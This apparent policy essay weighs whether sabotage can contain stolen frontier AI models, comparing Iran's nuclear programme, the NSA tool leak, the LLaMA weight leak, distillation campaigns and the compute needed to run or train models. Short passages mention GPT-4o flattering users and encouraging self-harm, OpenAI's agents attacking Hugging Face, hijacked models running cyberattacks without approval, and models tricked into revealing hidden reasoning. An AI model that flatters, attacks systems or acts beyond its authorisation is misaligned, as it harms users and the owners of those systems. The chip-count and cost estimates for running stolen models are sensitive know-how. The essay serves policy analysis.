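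Nobody outside Iran can check the state of its nuclear programme. Before the attacks, the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily. It withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, according to the text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

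On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel again went to war with Iran and hit nuclear facilities. According to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026), a ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June, but American attacks then resumed over a dispute about the Strait of Hormuz. The war was still unresolved on 4 December, when Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", as CBS News' *Live Updates* reported.

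Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the bombed facilities since June 2025. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) notes that this undercut Trump's case for the second war. His statement also matched written testimony by Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it. This is good evidence that the bombing put the known plants out of use, but much weaker evidence about undeclared sites, because Grossi was relying on satellite images of damaged facilities.

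In its latest report, dated 13 November, however, the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, and it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held any uranium, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium were also unknown, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

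Iran also retains all the people and knowledge it needs and most of the equipment, according to Ephraim Asculai, who spent four decades at Israel's atomic energy commission. In Arutz Sheva's *The threat from Isfahan*, he says the attacks caused a substantial delay but doubts that the damage will hold Iran back for more than another two or three years. This is one expert's judgement, and it resembles Robert Johnson's 1964 estimate that an attack on China's plants would gain four or five years at best.

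### Whether attacks on nuclear programmes work

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps gathered all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to target a country if they had fought it before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy interests diverged from their own. *Attacking the Atom* (2011), also by Kreps and Fuhrmann, examines whether such attacks delay the development of nuclear weapons, using a record that was short and mixed.

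Many of the attacks took place during larger wars, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Before 2025 the clearest cases outside such wars were Israel's destruction of reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Syria is not known to have rebuilt, though it was in civil war within four years. States also choose which programmes to attack, and if they choose the ones they fear most, they may be attacking the governments most determined to try again. A simple comparison with programmes that nobody attacked would then make bombing look less effective than it is.

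Iraq is the case that historians know best. Using new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, and that it started a secret one because of the attack. Losing the reactor set back Iraq's ability to make a bomb by forcing it to turn to uranium enrichment, a slower and more difficult route. But the attack also greatly increased Iraq's determination to have a bomb. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

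Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq might have decided to build a bomb anyway, and would then have had a reactor to help it. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The raid also led Iraq to hide its nuclear work. When the United States bombed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, American planners did not know about many of the nuclear sites. Inspectors found and dismantled them after Iraq's defeat.

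The same pattern is visible in Iran. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its nuclear programme, said in November 2026 that Iran had built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). He has an interest in blaming the attackers, but Fordow's location inside a mountain is hard to explain otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to leave their AI projects exposed so that deterrence stays stable, but Iran moved nuclear work underground when it faced a real threat of attack.

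### Whether compute can play the part of the enrichment plant

Nobody could take back Khan's stolen centrifuge designs, but Iran still needed large plants to use them. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear expert at Harvard, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* that there is no secret to making a bomb and that "the hard part is getting the [fissile] material". Decades after the theft, inspectors could still monitor Iran's plants and attackers could still damage them.

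Model weights are more like the enriched uranium than the blueprints, because the expensive work has already been done. Iran's enriched uranium is also the part of its programme that remains unaccounted for after two bombing campaigns. Weights are worse in one respect, because unlike uranium they can be copied and are not used up.

Compute can be a target, as the enrichment plant was, only where the danger is a successor model, which takes big data centres to train. Attacking or monitoring those sites could work even after the original model has spread, just as the attacks on Natanz worked long after Khan had sold the centrifuge design. A criminal group that only wants to run the original model needs no comparable facility that could be attacked or monitored.

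Attacking a data centre would also be harder to justify publicly than attacking a centrifuge plant, and would do more damage to ordinary life. The United States and its European allies see no civilian justification for enriching uranium to 60 per cent, so an attacker can cite that level as evidence of intent to build a weapon. The chips in a data centre may train a dangerous model one week and run a bank's software the next.

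Interdiction is more promising if it targets hardware. Copies of the weights would be as hard to intercept as Khan's electronic files, but advanced chips are physical goods that can be seized in transit, as the centrifuge parts aboard the *BBC China* were. Governments could share intelligence on suspicious orders and oblige every country to control exports, as they did in 2003 and 2004. These measures would do much more to hinder a state that lacked chips, as Libya lacked the industry to use its centrifuge designs, than a state that already had them.

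The largest difference between Khan's theft and the theft of AI models is time. More than ten years passed between Khan's theft and his first sales to Iran, and over thirty between the theft and Stuxnet, so states that had failed to stop the theft could still try several other measures. With stolen weights, misuse could begin before governments had confirmed the theft.

The attacks also ended the inspections that had shown outsiders what Iran possessed. This is a serious problem for MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage to secure inspections. An attacked state has good reason to expel inspectors, because they can tell the attacker what survived. Grossi could at least say how much uranium Iran had on the day the bombing began, but inspectors who lost access after a strike on an AI project would not know how many copies of its weights existed.

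## Two digital leaks: NSA hacking tools in 2017 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023

Khan's customers needed factories before they could use his designs. Two later leaks involved software that people could use as soon as they downloaded it, and the owners could not recall the copies. In 2017 hackers published tools that, according to Microsoft, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. In 2023 an unknown person posted the weights of LLaMA, a language model made by Meta, Facebook's parent company.

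### The patch, the leak and two attacks

On 7 January 2017 the Shadow Brokers, an anonymous hacker or group of hackers, announced an auction of dozens of NSA tools. They had shown outsiders only screenshots of code-named files, but the names were presumably enough to tell the NSA what it had lost. Microsoft cancelled its monthly update in February. On 14 March it released one that fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue, the tool soon used in two worldwide attacks. Gianpaolo Russo, writing for Indiana University, infers from this sequence that the NSA had warned Microsoft. The *Washington Post* later reported the same from unnamed sources, according to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*.

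The Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April, according to a US government alert, CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017). Microsoft reported in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that it had already fixed the flaws behind nine of the twelve tools its engineers examined, including four through the March update. The other three did not work on any version of Windows that it still supported. Fortune (2017) called the leak a dud, which was fair for computers that were kept up to date, but many were not.

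The WannaCry ransomware, which locked victims' files and demanded payment, began spreading on 12 May, 59 days after the fix. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), an inquiry by Britain's National Audit Office into the damage to the National Health Service. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, blamed North Korea and wrote that the attack had cost billions, according to Reuters' *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017). Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan also blamed North Korea.

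NotPetya followed on 27 June. It mainly targeted Ukraine's government, banks and energy companies, but its indiscriminate design made it spread much further, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. A *Wired* list on Zinio gives losses of about $870 million for the drug company Merck, $400 million for the delivery company FedEx and $300 million for the shipping company Maersk. It also cites a White House estimate of $10 billion in total losses.

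The security company ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). That share is hard to reconcile with the dollar estimate, because six foreign companies on *Wired*'s list account for about $2.3 billion, or 23 per cent of the total. ESET was probably counting infected machines.

### Accusations and punishment

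Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, but Russia denied responsibility. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. Three of NotPetya's victims together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020).

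Deterrence by punishment requires an identified culprit, and governments took about seven months to name one publicly for each of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Punishing the culprits was harder. At a White House (2017) briefing, Bossert said that the president had already used almost every means of pressure on North Korea short of starving its people. A White House statement on NotPetya promised "international consequences", but Fortune (2018) described the British and American threats of retaliation as vague.

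### What a strike could have hit

Once the tools were public, no attack on a single target could have removed them. If American agents had found the Shadow Brokers in late April and wrecked every computer they owned, anyone who had downloaded the tools would still have had them, including, presumably, the people behind both attacks. A raid on North Korea's hackers would not have stopped Russia's, or vice versa. The nearest thing to action against a holder came in December 2017, when Facebook, Microsoft and other companies shut down accounts that North Korean hackers were using, patched systems and disabled some of the hackers' tools. This disrupted one holder's operations but left other people's copies intact.

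In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military. The comparison conveys how serious the loss was, but it understates the difficulty of recovery. An army knows how many missiles are missing and can tell when it has seized or destroyed them all. The thieves took copies of the NSA's tools, which the agency still had, and nobody could count how many other copies existed.

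On the evening of the attack, a security researcher stopped WannaCry almost everywhere by finding and activating a kill switch in the program. This resembles the shared weakness discussed earlier, where a single remote command disables many holders at once. But the kill switch was in WannaCry, not in the leaked tool, which still worked when NotPetya used it 46 days later. Bossert admitted that finding the switch had been lucky and did not expect to be so lucky next time.

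The more lasting response was patching. An update removes the flaw that a tool depends on, so it protects the machine against every copy of the tool, including copies that no intelligence service knows about. Defenders do not have to find the holders, deter them or agree with other governments about who they are, but they do have to install the update. The National Audit Office found that the NHS's digital agency had alerted hospitals in March and April, but every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, according to Computing's *NHS could have avoided WannaCry simply by patching Windows 7*. Central Florida Public Media (2017) reported that after the attack Microsoft issued a fix even for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting. Bossert said that the map of victims reflected "the quality of the defenses" and not the attacker's intentions.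 Russia and China were among the countries that suffered badly.

The March update was only a partial defence against NotPetya, even for those who installed it promptly. According to InsideHook (2018), NotPetya combined the leaked tool with an older one that did not depend on the same flaw.

The patch also depended on the NSA, which knew which flaw the thieves could use and could tell Microsoft, though doing so ended the tool's usefulness to the NSA as well. Smith argued that governments should report such flaws to manufacturers from the start instead of stockpiling them. Bossert answered that the American government already disclosed almost 90 per cent of the flaws it found and kept the rest for national security. By his account, the government still kept a stock after losing some of its tools and seeing others use them around the world. The prospect of theft did not discourage the United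 States from keeping these flaws secret, though it may discourage a state from building something, as some defenders of MAIM hope.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models, the largest with 65 billion weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter account of the leak, LLaMA beat GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model of 2020, on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests. Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that barred commercial use.

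On 3 March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users' computers send pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The same day a user proposed adding the link to Meta's public page for the model's code. By the next day copies were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Someone with approved access presumably leaked the weights. If so, the leak is evidence about what happens when a company gives its weights to many outsiders, but not much evidence about whether hackers could have stolen them from Meta's own computers.

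On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove the copies, and Hugging Face complied. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, also warned users not to upload the weights, as Vice reported. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a copyright notice about a small program that downloaded LLaMA from elsewhere. GitHub applied the notice to the program and every copy other users had made of it, 403 collections of files in all.

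These requests achieved all they legally could, and the companies that received them cooperated within days. But the notice to GitHub removed only directions to the weights. The weights stayed on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them, and those people could keep sharing them.

Takedowns probably still had some effect. A casual user who found the first link dead might have given up, and an established company had good reason not to build a product on a model it had no right to use. Discouraging them helps if the danger grows with the number of users, but very little if one copy is enough for a catastrophe.

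### What people built, and what Meta did next

On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. Researchers at Stanford then published Alpaca, an inexpensive recipe for turning the smallest LLaMA model into an assistant comparable to one of OpenAI's commercial models. Alpaca did not depend on the leak, since Stanford's researchers could have applied to Meta for the weights, but anybody with a leaked copy could follow the recipe. In April the company Together AI began to recreate LLaMA's training data for public use. Even if Meta had deleted every leaked copy, other developers were already working on a replacement that Meta would not own.

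On 18 July, four and a half months after the leak, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed many commercial uses, subject to a list of prohibited uses. The leak may have made this decision easier, since restricting access to the first version had not kept it from anybody who wanted it. But CyberScoop reported that Meta had described even the restricted release as a step towards "further democratizing access" to AI research, so the company may well have been moving towards a wider release regardless of the leak.

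The LLaMA leak happened early in the technology's development. Meta lost some control over a research project, and people mainly feared things like more convincing spam. The largest Llama model of 2024 took about 70 times as much computation to train as the first LLaMA, and in April 2026 Meta replaced the family with a new one, Muse Spark. Anybody can now download open-weight models far stronger than the one that leaked.

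Later copies have been just as hard to recall. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required safety test. Several people had already downloaded it and put it back online, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), including Hendrycks, the lead author of the MAIM proposal, conclude that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies of a published model. They contrast this with a model that a company runs only on its own servers. When testers found in 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version.

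### What the leaks imply for futility

The NSA leak closely fits the first four steps of the futility argument. Thieves took a dangerous capability, copies reached an unknown number of holders, at least two hostile states seem to have used them, and nobody could have disabled every holder. The thieves also chose to publish the tools, which is the event the argument needs after the theft. But the case does not suggest that a state is helpless if it cannot destroy the copies, because each computer that was updated reduced the danger.

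The LLaMA leak is weaker evidence about dangerous models, because Meta responded with copyright letters and within months was giving away a better model. A government that regarded leaked weights as a weapon would go much further, perhaps by arresting people who shared them or ordering internet companies to block them. These measures might keep copies away from most people, but they would be unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service or a criminal who had downloaded the file on the first day.

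No state threatened to sabotage the NSA's toolmaking or Meta's training runs, so the two cases cannot show whether a credible threat would have stopped either owner from building what later leaked. They concern recall, the option left when deterrence has failed or nobody has tried it.

The leaked hacking tools and LLaMA also lost their value in different ways. A hacking tool exploits particular flaws, so it becomes less useful as computer owners fix them. A language model has many uses and does not depend on any single flaw that a manufacturer could fix. LLaMA fell out of use because better models replaced it, but a copy saved in March 2023 can still do everything it could do then. This is reassuring for a state worried about a rival's lead, since last year's model confers no advantage over this year's. It is much less reassuring if the worry is that the model could help somebody make a biological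 weapon, because that help would be as good in ten years as on the day of the theft unless defences against the weapon had improved.

Even patching would take longer against a stolen model that is good at finding software flaws. Patching the flaw that EternalBlue exploited stopped EternalBlue on every machine that received the update. But thieves could use the model to look for another flaw once defenders had fixed the first, so defenders would have to keep finding and fixing flaws faster than the thieves could exploit them. The model's original developer could help by using its own copy to run the same search first.

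## Who could use a stolen frontier model in 2026

People who downloaded LLaMA in 2023 could soon run it on ordinary computers. A frontier model of 2026 is far larger. A thief who wants help breaking into banks needs one or a few servers to run it, while a thief who wants to overtake the developer needs so many chips that only about a dozen companies have enough.

### Four ways to get a model's abilities

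Stolen weights give a thief the model's abilities but much less of the knowledge used to develop them. Banerjee argues that weights reveal a model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations, but little about how it was trained. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because the thief could ask the model about them.

In *distillation*, a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This transfers part of the stronger model's ability, but the developer must already have a decent model, engineers and chips for training. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a study of Chinese technical papers from 2024 to 2026, identifies step-by-step reasoning as the most valuable ability to copy, since it costs the most to build from scratch.

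The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, so anyone can download them and have the same control over the model that a thief would. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to remove the safeguards from a leading Chinese model.

Criminals also steal access to models that keep running on somebody else's machines. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that the security company Symantec caught with a decoy AI service. The tool searches the internet for unprotected models and, while their owners pay for the computing, instructs them to find new targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

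| Route | What the taker gets | What the taker needs | Can the owner end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The whole model, as of that day | Chips to run it | No |
| Distillation | An imitation of some abilities | Its own model, training chips and engineers | Only by refusing further questions |
| Open release | The whole model, legally | Chips to run it | No |
| Theft of access | Use of the model on the owner's machines | Very little | Yes, by closing the account or server |

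### Known and alleged thefts

There is still no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's best weights. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to get at their weights. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, that only a few thefts of any model's weights were known at that point. Khanna distinguished the same two dangers as the worked example. He wrote that theft by a hostile group outside government could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead.

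The clearest recent case is Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs AI models, mostly open-weight ones, for more than 10,000 customers. Hackers broke in twice in October 2026. The first time, they used the company's internal credentials and reached datasets and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. On 24 October they got in through an outside cloud provider. Inc. Russia reported that Fireworks later listed model weights among the exposed data. These were presumably models that customers had adapted for their own use, so the breach probably gave nobody a frontier model. But it does show how weights can escape through a contractor's own suppliers.

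Contractors also played a part in an April 2026 breach, when a small group got unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), again relaying Bloomberg, reports that the group guessed the model's online address, relying on details exposed in a breach of Mercor, which makes training data, and on one member's contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The group could use Mythos but did not take its weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access.

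In an earlier breach, in early 2023, a hacker entered an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology rather than model weights, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The hacker reportedly did not take training data or algorithms. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public.

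These cases came to light because the victims noticed. Banerjee suggests that a developer could catch a quieter thief by training a secret passphrase into its model, typing the phrase into a suspicious rival product and seeing whether the product responds as trained. The test works only if the thief offers the model to outsiders, so it would not catch a government that kept the model for its own hackers or researchers.

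### The distillation campaigns

Distillation, by contrast, is well documented. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of extracting American AI capabilities on an industrial scale. He said this let foreign companies release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

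The campaigns continued after his warning. According to Lawfare, a national security publication, Anthropic told lawmakers that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, cites a later Anthropic figure of more than 151 million messages in three months, or roughly 1.7 million a day, so either the campaign grew or Anthropic found more of it.

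On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published the most detailed account so far, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used grey-market resellers to get around bans on Chinese customers, and tricked models into narrating the reasoning behind their answers, which developers normally hide. MiniMax redirected its questions to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

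The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They say it went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which SecureWorld notes is an inference and a weaker claim than saying the state directed it. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

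Some of the dates in the case against DeepSeek don't fit together. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they say that R1 came out in early 2025. But their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3, but they do not explain. If this is a mistake, it hardly weakens the general charge, which rests on several companies' records as well as the government's.

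Distillation matters for the futility argument because it gives states a substitute for theft that needs no break-in. The distiller also owns the resulting model and can give it away, as these six companies mostly do.

### How far behind the free models are

How much a thief gains from stolen weights depends on what he could have downloaded legally. 80,000 Hours reports that, across dozens of AI tests, the best Chinese models now score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so free models are behind by roughly the same amount. DeepSeek estimates that its V4 model is three to six months behind, according to Lawfare. Moonshot concedes that its Kimi K3 trails the top American models overall but claims that it beats some of them at rebuilding software from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight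 AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Averages can hide the abilities that worry governments most. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, which trades as Z.AI, could build complete tools for exploiting software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier. The committee's chairmen want Americans to stop relying on Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the American standards institute NIST also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

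A criminal who steals a frontier model therefore gets a head start of roughly half a year over criminals who wait for open-weight models to catch up. That could be serious, since defenders would have had no time to prepare, but it is much less than the permanent advantage the futility argument implies. The head start would grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, which Beijing has reportedly considered.

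Over a few days in late September and early October, somebody used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks. Sabotage could not take free models like this one out of circulation, just as it could not have taken back the NSA's leaked tools.

### Running a copy

Chips can run a model quickly only if its weights are in their memory. Nvidia's H200, one of its top chips, holds 141 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model with a trillion weights needs eight H200s, which fit in a single server. Developers do not publish the size of their best models, but one with five trillion weights would need 36 chips, or five servers.

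At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour, one server costs about $17,500 a month and five cost about $88,000. A thief can reduce this cost by storing each weight less precisely, which makes the model smaller and slightly worse. Hugging Face ran a near-frontier model on its own machines to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents. It used GLM 5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, for the forensic analysis so that no stolen credentials left its systems, according to a passage quoted beneath its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

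A single server could run many AI agents at once. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that it had served all its users over one day with an average of 1,814 chips, which generated 168 billion tokens. That is about 740 million tokens a day for each server of eight chips. An AI agent writing 50 tokens a second continuously produces 4.3 million a day, so one server could run about 170 agents. With a larger model, or agents that read much more than they write, the number might fall to 17, which would still be a sizable team of hackers.

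For misuse, then, a copy of the model is harder to get than the chips to run it. Even a group without money could take computing power from its victims, as the tool that Symantec caught does. American chips are not essential either, since DeepSeek runs V4 on Huawei's Chinese-designed chips.

### Serving the public and automating research

Selling a stolen model to the world takes far more chips. DeepSeek ran its service on 1,814 chips in early 2025, but it was a fairly small company, though popular, and its models were built to be cheap to run. The chatbot of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, has about 380 million monthly users, and ChatGPT now has more than twice that many each week. Banerjee doubts that a thief could compete on price at that scale. The thief would also be selling a product that the victim could identify.

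Automated AI research needs chips to run the AI researchers and to train models that test their ideas. Running 5,000 AI researchers, in line with the thousands Hendrycks imagines, would take around 240 chips at DeepSeek's rate, or about 2,400 at a tenth of it. Many companies could afford that. But the researchers would also need enough chips for their experiments, or they would spend their time waiting for results. Banerjee considers an unreleased model the most valuable thing to steal for automating AI research. If the model sped up its developer's research fivefold, a thief who ran it in secret might speed up his own as much, but only if he had enough chips for the experiments.

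### Building a successor

Training costs vary enormously with the developer's ambition. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which the three agencies cite, the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on 2,048 Nvidia chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost $5.6 million. The agencies call this figure misleading because it omits the cost of data taken from American models, and DeepSeek also excluded its earlier research and experiments. Even so, any government and thousands of companies could afford $5.6 million.

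Keeping up with the frontier takes far more hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman et al., 2025) found that the largest system in March 2025, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, had 200,000 chips, about a hundred times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it drew 300 megawatts of power.

The same study gives an idea of who has compute on this scale. Its sample covered only part of the world's AI compute. The United States hosted about 75 per cent of the sample's total performance and China about 15 per cent, and companies owned about 80 per cent. 80,000 Hours gives a much wider gap, saying the United States now has 16 times as much computing power as China. That would leave China with less than 6 per cent of the world's AI compute, about half the share that AI 2027 imagined for mid-2026.

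China has enough AI researchers. More than half of the world's top ones took their first degrees there, and more of them are staying. But it lacks chips, because American and Dutch rules keep the best chipmaking machines and memory out of the country. Huawei, its leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips this year.

### How many could misuse a copy, and how many could race

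| Goal | Chips needed | Who could do it with a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Run it for hacking or weapons advice | 8 to about 40 | Any government, thousands of companies, many criminal groups |
| Run thousands of AI researchers | Hundreds to a few thousand, plus more for experiments | Dozens of companies and governments, most of them short of chips for experiments |
| Train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 | About 2,000 for eight weeks | Hundreds of organisations that can afford the rent, fewer with the staff |
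| Train a successor at the frontier | Over 100,000 | About a dozen companies in two countries |

The numbers of organisations in the middle rows are rough guesses, but no reasonable correction would close the gap between the top and bottom rows. Ordinary businesses already run models at the scale of the first row. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) has among its examples Airbnb and DoorDash, which used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance and similar tasks.

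The bottom row includes thirteen companies: the five American companies that Khanna wrote to, the six Chinese companies in the advisory, and ByteDance and Tencent. Thirteen is probably too many, since the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and some of them may not keep competing. Several would also have trouble getting 100,000 good chips in one place.

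Sabotaging data centres could therefore still slow the race among the dozen or so companies in the bottom row, but it could do very little about misuse by the thousands of parties in the top row.

### How much an attack on compute would gain

80,000 Hours reports that compute alone should put China about 13 months behind. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. These numbers all fit one simple rule. If *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, the lag in months is about

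3.25 × log₂ *R*.

A compute ratio of 16 gives a lag of 13 months. Counting distillation as a fourfold increase in Chinese compute reduces the ratio to 4 and the lag to 6.5 months, which matches the test results.

If an American attack destroyed half of China's compute, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from 4 to 8, and China's lag would rise from 6.5 months to 9.75. Attackers would have to destroy three quarters of China's compute to double the lag. Ending distillation altogether would also double it, without an attack on any data centre.

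China could catch up with the United States by destroying three quarters of American compute, but that would probably start a war. It could also catch up by stealing the newest American weights, though only until the next American model. This comparison fits Delaney's point that a trailing state able to copy the leader has little reason to attack it. It also helps explain why there is so much copying by China on the public record but no known Chinese attack on an American data centre.

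The rule is a rough fit to averages. A strike timed to ruin one important training run could do more harm than one would expect from the lost chips. If AI automated most research, three months might matter far more than it does now.

### Rented chips, scattered training and falling costs

Chinese companies do much of their AI work on chips rented abroad. American rules stop Nvidia from selling them its best chips, but the companies can still rent those chips in other countries. ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, Tencent rents from the American company Oracle, and most of the other rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. At the usual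 eight chips per server, that is around 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3.

A saboteur who wanted to stop such a project with force would have to bomb Malaysia or Norway, and Norway is a NATO ally. The United States has an easier option, which is to restrict the supply of chips. When it threatened to limit AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Renting chips abroad therefore weakens the threat of physical attack but gives more leverage to a country that controls the chip supply. China has no comparable leverage over American projects.

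Distributed training, in which developers split one training run among many sites, makes physical attack harder but does not reduce the number of chips needed. If 200,000 chips are spread evenly across 20 sites, an attacker has to hit ten sites to destroy half the chips. But the developer has to protect and power all 20, and the links between sites are slower than those inside a building, so the run takes longer or costs more. Few organisations could attempt this at the frontier, because few have enough chips.

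As methods improve, a given level of ability costs less to reach, so more groups can build a model as dangerous as today's best without stealing anything, and more could misuse one. The number of groups that can compete at the frontier need not rise, because the leaders also use the better methods and spend more each year. Destroying large data centres could delay the first model with a new dangerous ability, but once such a model existed, the ability would probably still spread within a year or so.

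In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. The attacks cut power and started fires, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Amazon warned that repairs would take a long time and advised customers in the region to move their work elsewhere. These sites mainly ran ordinary business software, so the attacks are weak evidence about what a strike would do to an AI project, but they do show that cheap weapons can put a modern data centre out of use for more than a few hours. Customers with a backup in another region could carry on.

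## Protecting model weights: fewer holders, larger leads

Sabotage can do little about the thousands of groups able to run a stolen frontier model, so the obvious remedy is to prevent the theft. If thieves never get the weights, they cannot spread them, and the first premise of the futility argument no longer holds. But good security also prolongs the leader's advantage, and a rival that can no longer count on stealing the model has more reason to attack the project.

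### Five levels of security

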